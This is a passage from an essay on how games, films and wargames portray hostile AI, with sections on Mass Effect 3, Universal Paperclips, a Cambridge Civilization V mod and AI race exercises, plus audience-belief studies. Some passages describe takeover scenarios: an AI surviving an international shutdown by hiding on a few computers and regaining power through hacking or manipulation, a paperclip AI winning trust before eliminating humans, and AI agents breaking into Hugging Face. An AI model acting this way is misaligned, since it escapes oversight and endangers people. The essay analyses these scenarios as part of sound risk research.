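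Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in 2022 that Yudkowsky was right about the critical try but tended to conflate it with the claim that people can't learn anything from earlier failures. Christiano expected them to learn a great deal. They can experiment on weaker systems, see how their methods fail, and improve them while the failures are still survivable. For example, OpenAI tightened its monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face. People may get only one critical try, but with enough practice their chance of success could be far better than 5 per cent.

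Much of the disagreement is about whether that practice would carry over. It did in *Portal*, because Valve used the same type of incinerator in the lesson and the last fight. It also did in 1969, when NASA landed astronauts on the Moon at the first attempt, two months after another crew had flown to within 16 kilometres of the surface and rehearsed nearly everything except the landing. But the Moon was the same for both crews, whereas an AI that could tell a rehearsal from the real thing might behave differently once the rehearsals were over.

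## Games in which the AI cannot be defeated

Some designers have tried to make an AI that the player cannot defeat. To do this, they have to give up something players usually expect, such as a final victory or a role on the human side. In *Alien: Isolation*, for example, players escape the alien that hunts them but can never kill it. Designers seldom make the AI completely unbeatable, and some games with a reputation for hopelessness contain a way to stop it.

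### The game nobody was supposed to win

In Harlan Ellison's 1967 short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", a war computer called AM has wiped out nearly everyone. It leads its five prisoners on a long walk to a store of tinned food but gives them nothing to open the tins with. A fight breaks out, and two of the prisoners, Ted and Ellen, realise they can free the others from AM by killing them. AM stops Ted before he can kill himself and turns him into a shapeless blob that can't harm itself.

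Years later the publisher Cyberdreams asked Ellison to make the story into a game. In *Interview with Harlan Ellison* (Toperzer, 2013), Ellison recalled telling the company at the outset, "I'm going to create a game you cannot win". People there protested that this wasn't fair. Ellison replied that he didn't care about the players, who ought to be outdoors planting trees, and that the game was supposed to frustrate them. By his account, the company gave in.

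The publisher was asking for the fair chance that Juul thinks good games offer. Ellison disliked video games, but he also had an artistic reason for refusing. In the story, death is the only escape from AM, so killing a friend becomes an act of mercy, and Ellison wanted players to face that choice too. They wouldn't have to if they could destroy AM.

Cork (2025), in *What Is I Have No Mouth, And I Must Scream?*, reports that David Sears, a former magazine editor who designed the game with Ellison, told him, "We can't have only negative, punishing endings." Sears thought players would not put up with that. He suggested an ending in which humanity gets another chance, and pointed out that in a world of Ellison's making, people might well waste it.

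The game came out on Halloween 1995, with Ellison as the voice of AM. AM puts each prisoner through a separate ordeal based on their past, and the player guides them through it. One prisoner, Gorrister, finds his wife hanging from a meat hook. He has to forgive her, and the player makes him do so by taking her off the hook. Ellison was sure no one would think of this, but the producer, David Mullich, explained that players would try it first because they click on everything.

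After the five ordeals, the player learns that AM has a weak point. Cobbett, in *I Have No Mouth and I Must Scream*, explains that the Russian and Chinese computers have been secretly trying to bring AM down, which gives the prisoners a way into its core. There the player can take control of AM's ego, id and superego. If everything goes perfectly, the prisoners also discover some people frozen on the Moon who may be able to resettle the Earth, though only one of the five lives to see it. In the worse endings, any survivor becomes the blob from the story, whether the winner is AM or the other two computers, which are just as spiteful.

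Despite Ellison's refusal, the finished game therefore has an ending in which AM loses. The route to it is familiar, with a few people using inside help to reach the one place where the machine is vulnerable. Winning requires a much greater sacrifice than usual, and in 2013 Ellison was still saying that "in a sense" nobody could win, which is true if winning means saving all five prisoners.

The game was unwinnable in France and Germany, but only because of censorship. The versions sold there left out the ordeal of Nimdok, a prisoner who had been a doctor and experimented on people in Nazi concentration camps. According to Cobbett, the good ending requires Nimdok to sacrifice himself, so players of those versions could not reach it.

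### Refusing to choose in *Mass Effect 3*

Game designers find it awkward to show an enemy that is much stronger than the hero. Young (2015), in *Mass Effect Retrospective 10*, points out that in a conventional story the hero fights the villain around the middle and loses, which shows how dangerous the villain is. In a game, losing a fight normally means dying and trying again. A designer can make the villain invincible for that fight, but players resent working hard at a rigged fight. They also resent watching a cutscene in which their character loses a fight they think they could have won. Young's least bad option is to let the player win and then have the villain escape in a cutscene, although this undermines the purpose of the fight by showing that the villain can be beaten.

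In the *Mass Effect* games, the Reapers are starships that harvest civilisations every fifty thousand years, and they are far too strong for the galaxy's fleets to defeat. The player's character, Commander Shepard, spends much of *Mass Effect 3* (2012) uniting the galaxy's forces against them, mainly so that the fleets can get a device called the Crucible into position. Earlier civilisations, hoping the device might save somebody, each worked on its design before the Reapers destroyed them.

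At the end of Mass Effect 3, the Catalyst, the AI that made the Reapers, explains Shepard's three options. Shepard can destroy all synthetic life in the galaxy, including the Reapers and some of Shepard's own allies. Shepard can take control of the Reapers by giving up their human body and replacing the Catalyst. Or Shepard can merge organic and synthetic life everywhere, which the Catalyst prefers. Kotaku (2024) called this a choice between genocide, dictatorship and forced evolution, and defended it as a fitting end to a story about sacrifice.

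All three choices end the harvest, so one person in one place can stop an enemy that no navy could defeat. The Reapers' own maker even tells Shepard how to do it.

Many players hated this ending. In a petition quoted by PC Gamer, players insisted that Shepard must live and that they must be able to eliminate the Reapers without also destroying the Geth, a race of machines. Another petition, with 13,000 signatures, asked that players who got everything perfect see Shepard grow old with Liara, an alien archaeologist, and their "little blue children". Some fans sent threats. Axios' *Controversial ending of "Mass Effect 3" revisited* (2021) recounts that others sent cupcakes mocking the three choices.

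The lack of a clean victory was only one of the players' complaints. Jay Turner, who wrote for the second and third games, told TheGamer that he was upset, on a replay, to find that his decisions had only changed the colour of the explosions at the end. A player who had spent a hundred hours making choices could object to that without wanting the war to be easier to win.

In June 2012 BioWare, the studio behind the games, released a free "Extended Cut" with longer closing scenes and a fourth choice, which lets Shepard refuse to use the Crucible. The Catalyst answers, "So be it", and the Crucible shuts down. According to a fan transcript of *Mass Effect 3*, the scene then moves forward about 50,000 years to an underground chamber, where a recording of Liara says, "We fought as a united galaxy, but it wasn't enough." Shepard can also refuse by shooting the Catalyst. Lowdown Blog's *Mass Effect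 3 Extended Cut* (2012) describes the reviewer doing this out of sheer dislike for the character and accidentally dooming the galaxy.

This is a real defeat, and an unusual one, because the story shows what followed instead of sending the player back to try again. The writers still softened it with a last scene, in which an adult of some later people tells a child that those who came before fought a terrible war "so we wouldn't have to", and that the records they left are the reason for the present peace. Those records included plans for the Crucible. Someone evidently dealt with the Reapers, but the scene doesn't explain how.

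Some players thought refusing was foolish. IBTimes UK's *‘Mass Effect 3’ Extended Cut DLC* quoted three posts from BioWare's forum. One poster said people refused out of pride and to spite BioWare, with no logical reason. Another argued that feeling morally superior is pointless against machines that carry out orders and feel no hatred, and asked whether people would still refuse after watching children being herded into the grinders. This second poster recognized the difference between a hostile enemy and an indifferent one. A news site picked these posts, so they can't show how common the view was.

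*Player Choices in Mass Effect* (Dygas, 2021) reports the figures BioWare later published for *Mass Effect: Legendary Edition*, a 2021 reissue of the trilogy.

| Choice | Share of players |
|---|---|
| Destroy all synthetic life | 45% |
| Merge organic and synthetic life | 30% |
| Control the Reapers | 17% |
| Refuse, and lose the war | 8% |

Ninety-two per cent of players picked one of the three ways to stop the Reapers, despite the sacrifice each required. The figures don't record players' reasons. Some of the other 8 per cent may have fired at the Catalyst in annoyance, or to see the scene before loading an earlier save.

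BioWare's staff disagreed about whether to change the ending. The gameplay designer Manveer Heir thought it would open Pandora's box, according to Axios, and the work meant more long hours for an already exhausted team. Chris Hepler, one of the writers, told TheGamer that much of the criticism was legitimate and that he felt better about the game afterwards.

### Hiding from the AI, or becoming it

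*AI War: Fleet Command* (2009), a strategy game from Arcen Games, begins after humanity has lost. Two AIs control almost the whole galaxy, and the player commands the remaining humans from a single planet. The AIs could crush them at once, but leave them alone because they seem too weak to matter and most of the AIs' forces are busy elsewhere.

*AI War* tracks the AIs' attention with a number called AI Progress. It goes up whenever the player captures a planet, and as it rises the AIs send bigger attacks and better ships. Destroying certain targets, such as data centres, brings it down a little. A planet is therefore worth taking only if it strengthens the player more than it provokes the AIs, whereas in most strategy games each conquest makes the next one easier. Good players take a few valuable planets, slip past the rest, and save their strength for an attack on the two AIs' home worlds.

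The player can win that attack, so the AIs are beatable. The designer has replaced open war with something closer to stealthy raids, which succeed because the AIs respond only in proportion to the threat. The game works only if they behave this way. A superintelligence with the same fleets would have good reason to wipe out the last humans early, when doing so would take almost no effort.

*Universal Paperclips* (2017), by Frank Lantz, the designer who described Bowser as a subroutine, can be won without anyone defeating the AI, because the player is the AI. Its goal is to make paperclips, as in Bostrom's thought experiment, and it begins by making one with each click of a button. It earns people's trust by solving their problems (curing male baldness earns more trust than curing cancer), which lets it expand its memory and processing power. Eventually it releases a swarm of hypnotic drones,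 and humans disappear from the game without a battle. The AI uses up the Earth and then the rest of the universe, and its only serious opponents are copies of its own probes whose goals have drifted. The game ends when there is nothing left to turn into paperclips. For a few hours the player pursues the AI's goal, to which people are at first useful and then irrelevant.

### Losing to a number

In January 2018 the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) released a modified version of the strategy game *Civilization V* in which a superintelligence can destroy humanity without fighting anybody. CSER studies dangers that could end civilisation. Shahar Avin, a researcher there, managed the project, and Shai Shapira programmed it. Avin said they wanted players to experience the difficult decisions on the way to superintelligent AI.

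A civilisation can normally win a science victory in *Civilization V* by launching a spaceship. In the Cambridge version, it must instead collect enough AI research points to build a superintelligence. Rock Paper Shotgun's *How the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's Civ V mod* explains that every AI research centre in the world, whoever owns it, adds to a single risk counter. If the counter reaches 800, a rogue superintelligence takes over and everyone loses at once. Players can build safety centres to slow the counter, but the technology for these comes later than the technology for research. Developing military AI gives an army an advantage but adds a lot to the risk.

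A simplified version with invented numbers shows why this could produce a race. In it, each research centre produces 10 points of research and 1 point of risk per turn, and a civilisation needs 2,000 research points to win. Only the last row of the table includes safety centres.

| Research centres in the world | Risk added per turn | Turns needed to win | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One civilisation has 10 and nobody else has any | 10 | 20 | It wins with the counter at 200 |
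| Five civilisations have 10 each | 50 | 20 | Everyone loses on turn 16 |
| One has 20 and the other four have 10 each | 60 | 10 | The leader wins with the counter at 600 |
| Five have 20 each | 100 | 10 | Everyone loses on turn 8 |
| Five have 10 each, and safety centres halve the risk | 25 | 20 | They finish together, with the counter at 500 |

If all five build at the same pace, they are heading for disaster. Any one of them could avoid it and win by doubling its research, because it would finish before the counter reached 800. But if they all double their research, the disaster comes in half the time. They would do better to agree to wait for safety centres, if each could trust the others not to race ahead.

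Rock Paper Shotgun's reviewer felt none of this pressure, because by the time AI research became available, their civilisation was so far ahead of its neighbours that it could wait for safety centres and had no use for military AI. The reviewer attributed this partly to the difficulty settings, one of which was a little too easy and the next far too hard. A civilisation with no serious rivals also wins comfortably in the simplified version. The lesson about racing therefore depends on strong opponents, which *Civilization V* often lacks by that stage of the game.

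The same reviewer's main objection was that players can see the counter and know where it has to stop. In reality, much of the danger comes from not knowing when an AI would become able to take over. With a known limit of 800, a counter at 700 is safe. If the limit were equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1,600, its average would still be 800, but a counter that reached 700 would have had a 700 in 1,600 chance, or about 44 per cent, of setting off the disaster, and every new research centre would add to the risk. The reviewer admitted that a sudden ending nobody could foresee wouldn't be much fun in a game as long as *Civilization*.

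Mike Cook, a researcher who built the game-designing program Angelina, criticised the whole project in a blog post. *We have to be twice as careful when talking about difficult topics* (2018), a discussion page on the website MetaFilter, quotes the post at length. Cook disputed Avin's remark that games are an excellent way to deliver a complex message. In the modified game, a rogue AI is certain to take over unless players prevent it, though the game could have made this only a possibility. Cook thought players would conclude that AI is fundamentally unsafe and that any experiment with it leads to ruin. They might believe this because the game carried Cambridge's name. The game's remedy was a safety laboratory, which Cook assumed was modelled on CSER. According to Rock Paper Shotgun, Cook said the project felt like "a branding activity for the lab".

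Cook is right about the rules. A designer could answer the objection by replacing the counter with a small chance of disaster each turn, but this would be hard on players. Even a 1 per cent chance per turn would end about 63 per cent of games within 100 turns (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). The complaint about branding is weaker. CSER benefits when people worry about AI, which is a reason to check its claims but doesn't make them false. The reviewer was more concerned that the game barely explained the danger, and did not think the danger was exaggerated. The arguments are in the game's built-in encyclopedia, which the reviewer found only after finishing.

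In CSER's game, nobody can fight a rogue superintelligence, find its weak point or switch it off. CSER's designers came closer than the others to what Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe. They kept the game winnable by putting all the important decisions before the superintelligence exists.

### Exercises in which people lose

Researchers and officials also play out AI crises around a table in scenario exercises or wargames, some of them run by RAND. The organizers don't have to please a paying audience, so they can let the players lose.

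In April 2025 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about AI systems that take over AI research and soon become superintelligent. One participant has described an exercise based on it in Washington, D.C., whose players included well-known AI thinkers and former government officials. The AI went rogue openly, which gave the players as clear a warning as they could hope for. They responded by getting AI shut down internationally, including unplugging all the servers.

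The players still concluded that they had lost. The shutdown had taken a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end, most of the players agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everybody and regain power, perhaps by hacking, by manipulating people or by a method that hadn't occurred to them. They had also switched off every other AI that might have helped to fight it.

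The exercise is a good counterexample to stories in which an AI runs in one place and shutting it down ends the harm. It is limited as evidence about real AI because nobody played out the AI's comeback. The players judged that the comeback would succeed, assuming that a superintelligence could survive and plan on a handful of computers. If it had needed a large data centre to run, the same shutdown would have counted as a victory.

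A larger record exists for *Intelligence Rising*, an exercise that Avin helped create. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, nearly 200 hours in total. Four teams represent the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn covers two years. The teams choose up to two policies and decide what AI research to pursue, and they can keep some of this secret. A facilitator determines what happens, often using dice. Each team has its own conditions for winning, and under some conditions everybody loses.

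The research leads towards what the designers call radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Nobody plays or fights this AI. When a team deploys one, a dice roll decides whether it is safe. Several teams often reach it on the last turn, and then each has to roll. If any of the systems is unsafe, the story ends badly.

This makes several finishers much more dangerous than a single winner. If each system has, for example, an 80 per cent chance of being safe, the world has an 80 per cent chance of a good ending with one system, 64 per cent with two (0.8 × 0.8), and about 51 per cent with three.

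No team put off using its AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Companies spent a lot of time telling governments how much safety mattered, then often neglected it themselves. In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Spying was so common that teams frequently discovered near the end that a rival had stolen their work.

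Outcomes were better when governments started cooperating early, and when players paused AI development before it reached the most advanced systems. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that pauses often prevented a catastrophe, though they think such caution may be less realistic. In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or to build the AI jointly, somebody usually cheated. Even when everyone kept to an agreement, dice rolls typically still decided the ending.

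These results can't show how dangerous a real AI would be, because the facilitators chose how to determine whether a system was safe, and they didn't all do it the same way. The same three people helped design the game, ran it and wrote up what they remembered, and they had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge all of this and add that, as facilitators, they steered the stories, sometimes unintentionally.

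The results are more useful as evidence about the players. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and five took place at conferences where most people already worried about AI. Even these players never held back at the last moment. But they were playing a game for a few hours, with a win condition, and nobody would die if they lost. A real company director might be more careful, or might have even more to gain from finishing first.

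A facilitator's assumptions can also prove more accurate than expected. When the designers built *Intelligence Rising* in 2019, they made AI advance faster than they thought it would, partly to jolt the players and partly to keep the politics familiar. By 2024 they had found, to their chagrin, that the game's pace was closer to reality than their own forecasts.

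## Do audiences learn that a hostile AI can be beaten?

A player who has beaten SHODAN and GLaDOS, and has watched Ethan Hunt trap the Entity in a storage drive, might come to think that people could beat a real AI too if it ever turned on them. Nick Bostrom's good-story bias is an early version of this worry. It depends on four premises:

1. Hostile AIs usually lose in games and films.
2. Stories change what people believe about the real world.
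3. People who know many such stories believe that somebody could stop a real hostile AI.
4. That belief makes people less careful about AI.

The first premise is probably true, at least for films. The evidence on the second is mixed, and there is little evidence on the other two. The closest studies deal with television, films and news headlines, and none measured what people believed about real AI after beating an AI boss in a game.

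### How often the AI loses

Boyd, in *What 100 Years of Movies Say About the Probability of AI Doom*, sorted 157 films about AI by how they end. In 81 of them, an AI becomes dangerous and somebody stops it. In 20, the AI wins permanently, and in the other 56 it never causes a catastrophe. People therefore win in about 80 per cent of the 101 films where AI poses a serious threat.

This is one blogger's count, and the text also gives the number of films as 61. Some of the classifications are debatable. Boyd says the threat in *The Terminator* is averted "sort of", because the heroine survives but the war is still coming. If 20 of the 81 victories were postponements like this one, the share would fall to 60 per cent. The count also gives every film the same weight. Boyd classes *The Matrix* as a victory for the machines, and far more people have seen it than most of the others.

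In a larger analysis, Stat Significant, a newsletter about statistics and culture, trained a model to find the AI characters in more than 24,000 Wikipedia film summaries and classify their relationships with humans. This can show how often an AI is the villain, but not how often the villain is beaten.

Boyd counted only films. In games, SHODAN, GLaDOS and HADES all lose, the Reapers lose unless the player refuses to use the Crucible, and AM loses in its game's best ending. But people discuss these five because they are memorable, so they aren't a fair sample of AI villains. A count of endings would also leave out the times the AI wins before a player beats it.

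### From stories to beliefs

Researchers have studied a similar lesson in television drama, where wrongdoers usually get what they deserve. In a study that OnFiction (2008) summarised, Markus Appel examined whether people who watch a lot of it come to think that the real world is just. He asked 515 television viewers how many hours they watched in each of 19 genres, from the evening news to soap operas, and whether they thought the world was just and whether they thought it was frightening.

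In Appel's survey, people who watched more television of all kinds were more likely to find the world frightening, and those who watched more fiction were more likely to find it just. A film about a defeated AI might encourage both beliefs, since it shows a terrible danger and then a victory over it. But a survey can't show that television caused either belief. People who already think the world is just may enjoy stories that fit that belief.

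A later study did not find the same link for crime drama, where the police nearly always catch the culprit. In *The Cultivation of Idealistic Moral Expectations*, Bilandzic, Schnell and Sukalla (2019) surveyed 520 German adults using Appel's questions about justice. They also asked how often people watched crime series, on a scale from 0 to 7. Each extra point of crime viewing went with a drop of 0.02 points on the seven-point scale of belief in a just world, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Each extra hour a day of television of any kind went with a rise of about 0.06 points, which was on the edge of statistical significance.

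In a separate test, 291 other Germans read a description of a just world and rated how typical it was of different kinds of programme. Crime series scored highest, with an average of 4.4 out of 7. But the people in the main survey rated their own belief in a just world at 3.4, a little below the middle of the scale. People seem able to recognise a pattern in fiction without expecting it in real life.

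Bilandzic and colleagues found that people who are easily absorbed in stories believed more strongly in a just world. The correlation was 0.20, so differences in absorption could account for about 4 per cent of the differences in belief. If people were learning this belief from crime drama, watching a lot of it should have had the most effect on those who were easily absorbed, but the survey showed no such pattern. Perhaps trusting people are more easily absorbed in stories.

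The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans for a study of films about killer robots, published in 2018. They described the study on the website Good Authority. Respondents said which films and series they had seen from a list of popular science fiction, and gave their views on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. The researchers asked half of them about films first, to test whether thinking about science fiction would change their views on weapons.

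Thinking about films beforehand made no significant difference to the sample's overall views on the weapons, and neither did calling them "killer robots". But the heaviest science fiction viewers opposed the weapons more than other people did, especially if they had just been thinking about films. Young and Carpenter call this effect strong, though their summary gives no figure for it. The films may not have caused the difference, since heavy viewers chose to watch them.

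These results don't suggest that films make people relaxed about dangerous machines. Viewers could still be overconfident, because someone who wants to avoid a war against robots might also expect to win it.

Another survey found that older people who remembered more robots from films were less anxious about robots, and this seemed to hold even when the robots they remembered were threatening. Sundar, Waddell and Jung (2016), in *The Hollywood robot syndrome*, wanted to know whether older people would accept robots as carers. According to Penn State's *Hooray for Hollywood robots*, they asked 379 adults aged 60 to 86 to list up to three films with a robot in them, and 160 named one film, 129 named two and 90 named three.

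That result fits the worry about complacency better, because remembering the Terminator was associated with feeling calmer. But people who like robots probably find it easier to remember films about them. Everyone in the analysis could name at least one such film, so it couldn't compare them with people who knew none. Participants were also thinking about a machine that might fetch them a glass of water, and someone could welcome that and still fear a superintelligence.

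One of the two surveys of film audiences points towards opposition and the other towards acceptance. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a review of research published up to 2025, concludes that science fiction gives people a frame of reference for thinking about AI, but that its effects on the general public are complex and depend heavily on context.

### Do games teach more than films?

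Playing a game might affect people more than watching a film, since players make decisions and get better with practice. Michael Cook, who also criticised the Cambridge version of *Civilization V*, argues in *The Social Responsibility of Game AI* (2021) that games are one of the few places where people can encounter AI and learn about it in a controlled way. He cites a 2019 British government survey in which only one person in ten claimed to know a lot about AI. People who know little about AI may be more open to what a game shows them, although Cook offers no evidence that they are.

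In an experiment reported in *The As-If Machine* (2026), participants worked with an AI system to write about their own lives in a possible future. This made distant policy risks feel closer than a ready-made story did. One of the risks concerned science funding, and none of the stories was about a hostile AI. Both futures were bad, so the study doesn't show what happens when people write stories in which they win.

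Taking part may also make people harder to mislead. *The As-If Machine* argues that people who help to write a story are at less risk of manipulation than people who passively take in what an AI has written, though some risk remains. The same might be true of games, since a player who has spent an hour looking for a boss's weak point knows that somebody put it there.

### "It's only a game"

Players have good reason to know that games are winnable by convention. They bought the game expecting that they could finish it, and they have seen the arrows that tell them when to strike. They also know that they can't reload an earlier save in real life. People who beat a chess program on its easiest setting don't usually conclude that they could win the world championship. The German results fit this, although they come from two different groups. One group recognised justice as typical of crime series,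 and the other, on average, slightly disagreed that the world is just.

However, people sometimes pick up false beliefs from stories they know are invented. In *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, Appel and Richter (2007) gave 81 people either a story containing true and false statements about real-world topics or an unrelated story. Those who read the false statements were considerably more likely to believe them.

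The effect was even larger in a group that Appel and Richter tested two weeks later. Readers were less certain of their beliefs just after finishing the story, but by then their certainty was back to normal. One explanation is that people remember a claim for longer than they remember its source.

This experiment was small, but unlike the surveys it assigned people to stories, so the change can be attributed to the story. It is only indirect evidence that games teach players that AI can be beaten. Appel and Richter's story stated its false claims outright, whereas nothing in *Portal* states that engineers could defeat a real AI by burning its parts. A player would have to infer a general rule from GLaDOS's defeat and apply it outside the game, and people may be more cautious about doing that than about believing a passing remark in a story.

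A better reply to the objection, close to Yudkowsky's point about fictional evidence, is that people can reason from a story without believing it. People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. Someone who tries to imagine a hostile AI may think first of Skynet and its metal skeletons, and may have no other example. An AI that quietly made itself indispensable to banks and hospitals would be harder to picture.

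The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from AI and other technologies, ran into this problem when it sought press coverage. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's Futures Program, said in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that at first "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it". Editors presumably chose those pictures because readers would recognise them at once, not because they believed in Terminators themselves.

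So the objection works well against the idea that players mistake a game for a forecast, but less well against the idea that games supply the examples people reason from. Those examples needn't make people confident that a hostile AI can be beaten, though. A picture of a metal skeleton shows the threat, but the reader has to remember that it was defeated.

### What people expect from an uncontrolled AI

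Some writers have noticed that people usually defeat hostile AI in fiction. A commentator for the business technology site Verdict wrote that two films of the 2020s, *T.I.M.* and *Atlas*, both highlight "humanity's ability to overcome malicious AI". But this remark is only about two films, and it doesn't show that audiences expect people to win in reality.

To find out, a pollster would have to ask people whether humans could stop an AI that was trying to take over. Questions about whether people fear AI, or think it is developing too fast, don't measure this. Cook cites a 2019 survey of 150,000 people in 142 countries in which 30 per cent thought AI would mostly do harm. The other 70 per cent might have expected humans to defeat a hostile AI or thought one would never exist, and many had probably never considered the possibility.

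*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. It surveyed 1,110 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, mostly from Germany and the Netherlands, about what AI would be like in ten years. Each person rated 15 statements chosen at random from 71. The scores are averages on a scale from −100 (very unlikely) to +100 (very likely), not percentages of people.

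| Statement about AI in ten years | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Humans can no longer control it | +18.1 | −24.2 |
| It is more intelligent than humans | +17.6 | −5.9 |
| It considers humans a threat | −11.6 | −46.7 |
| It destroys humanity | −19.8 | −76.0 |

On average, the public thought it fairly likely that people would lose control of AI, but fairly unlikely that AI would destroy humanity. People could have learned this from films in which the machine breaks loose and the hero stops it. But they might also think that an uncontrolled AI would be a nuisance, or would cause serious harm short of extinction. The survey didn't include a question about the reasons for their answers.

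The experts' answers weaken the explanation from films. Experts thought both outcomes less likely than the public did, but the gap between their two scores was bigger, at about 52 points compared with 38. If films had produced the gap, they would apparently have influenced AI researchers more than everyone else. More likely, people in both groups see a big difference between losing control of a technology and dying because of it.

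The two scores are also hard to compare because they come mostly from different people. Each person rated 15 of the 71 statements, so the chance that someone rated both statements in any given pair is 15/71 × 14/70, or about 4 per cent. Everyone also answered before the break-ins by AI agents in 2026, which may have changed some minds.

A better poll would ask separately how likely people think it is that an AI will try to take over, and how likely they think it is that humans would win if it did. It could also ask how they think humans would win. "Somebody would switch it off" and "governments would have prevented it" are both optimistic answers, but only the first resembles the ending of an action film.

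### Is Skynet too interesting?

The philosophers Nicholas Agar and Murilo Vilaça think that films about AI distort people's judgement in the opposite direction, making them worry too much. *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* (2025) applies the sociologist Max Weber's idea of charisma to dangers. Weber used the term for leaders whom people treat as having exceptional or even superhuman powers. Conservationists have noticed something similar with animals. The public cares a great deal about the Siberian tiger but hardly at all about the sandy blind mole-rat, which is also endangered.

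Skynet is the tiger in this comparison, and climate change is the mole-rat. Agar and Vilaça's argument goes roughly like this:

1. People have a limited amount of worry to spend, an idea they take from the psychologist Elke Weber.
2. Some things that make people worry more about a danger are evidence about it, such as a new scientific report. Others, such as a well-made film, are not.
3. Skynet is a gripping villain, so films have added to people's worry about superintelligence without adding evidence.
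4. People are therefore likely to worry too much about superintelligence and too little about duller dangers.

They compare Skynet with the fungus in the television series *The Last of Us*, which infects people and destroys civilisation. The series is good, but it gives nobody a reason to expect such a fungus, whereas a study showing that related fungi had begun to infect mice would.

The distinction between evidence and drama is useful, but the conclusion needs more support. Agar and Vilaça acknowledge that they haven't tried to work out how much worry superintelligence deserves, so they can't show that people worry about it too much. A film could also push people towards the right level of worry by accident. One of the paper's reviewers suggested that *The Day After Tomorrow* had done this for climate change, despite its scientifically absurd sudden ice age.

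Other evidence suggests that people's capacity for worry isn't strictly limited, at least about AI. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three experiments with a total of 10,800 people for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its present harms, or about its benefits. According to the University of Zurich (2025), people stayed concerned about present harms such as bias, whereas a fixed amount of worry would have made those who saw the catastrophic headlines less concerned about them. The experiments used headlines rather than stories and compared only dangers from AI, so a story about Skynet might still make people worry less about climate change.

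Agar and Vilaça say little about whether people expect to beat Skynet, but they suggest that people would sooner think about which weapons might work against a Terminator than about when a lockdown might be the right response to a disease. People are more inclined to think about fighting a threat when it has a body. Skynet could therefore change what people think the problem is, even if it doesn't change how much they worry.

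Vivid stories seem to have an advantage over duller material. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a test of ways to communicate AI risks, in which the most compelling account was about one identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by an AI. It was the only invented account, while the others came from news reports. Its focus on a victim suggests that a story can hold people's attention without a hero who puts things right.

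### Complacency or confidence?

Boyd calls AI films "warnings built around wish fulfillment", because they present a machine that could end everything and then a brave human who stops it. If audiences absorb both parts, they might relax because they expect somebody to deal with the problem, or they might take the danger seriously because they think it is worth resisting.

The extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992, helps to separate these possibilities. It explains why frightening messages sometimes change people's behaviour and sometimes don't. In the model, someone who hears a warning first judges how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they do nothing. If it frightens them, they then judge their efficacy, meaning whether any response would work and whether they could carry it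 out.

People try to control a danger if they think they can do something about it. If they think they can't, they try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or getting angry with whoever brought it up. For example, a smoker who learns about lung cancer and is offered a place on a course for quitting may sign up, but one who has failed to quit six times and hears only how painful the disease is may change the channel.

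The same defeated AI could lead to quite different responses, depending on what people take from the story.

| What someone takes from the story | How big the danger seems | What they can do about it | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hero will stop the AI | Small, because it will pass | Nothing is necessary | They ignore the issue |
| People like me can help to stop it | Large | Something useful | They act |
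| Nobody could stop it | Large | Nothing useful | They avoid the subject |

People who worry about beatable bosses have the first row in mind. Those who defend hopeful stories have the second in mind, and can point out that an unbeatable AI might put people in the third. The model doesn't establish which row describes real audiences, but it shows that belief in victory isn't enough to make people complacent, because it also matters whether they think victory depends on them.

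The model is about actions available to the person who hears the warning, so making the player do the work may not be enough for games to favour the second row. A player of *System Shock* becomes confident about flipping switches and shooting a cone in cyberspace, which nobody will need to do outside the game. Most people's real options are more like voting, supporting a law, or refusing to use a product. A game could leave a player feeling powerful without making any of these seem worthwhile.

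Studies of frightening messages in general suggest that they work better when they also tell people they can do something about the danger. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers, covering about 27,000 people. On average, frightening messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, so a typical person who received one scored higher than about 61 per cent of those in the comparison groups. The average shift was 0.43 standard deviations when the message told people they could do something about the danger, and 0.21 when it didn't.

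On these figures, fear without efficacy still worked a little, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which it backfired. This goes against the most pessimistic prediction of Witte's model. A 2013 analysis by Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues, which used stricter criteria for including studies, found that threatening messages worked only on people with high efficacy. Researchers still disagree about whether fear alone has a weak effect or none, but both analyses support telling people what they can do.

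Most of this research is about health, where the useful action is usually clear and one person can take it. Somebody who is afraid of skin cancer, for example, can put on sunscreen. An individual can't align a superintelligence alone, and experts disagree about which laws would help. It may therefore be harder for messages about AI to give people an accurate sense of efficacy.

Research on AI and jobs offers some more relevant evidence. Armin Granulo, Andreas Raff and Christoph Fuchs found that people who see AI as replacing workers become less engaged in politics and less inclined to see democracy as legitimate. The finding fits the third row of the table, in which people withdraw from a danger that seems inevitable. In AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a ‘job killer’ negatively influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026), Granulo suggests telling people that the future of AI isn't predetermined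 and that democratic choices can shape it. But people may react differently to the prospect of losing a war with machines, which is much less familiar than losing a job.

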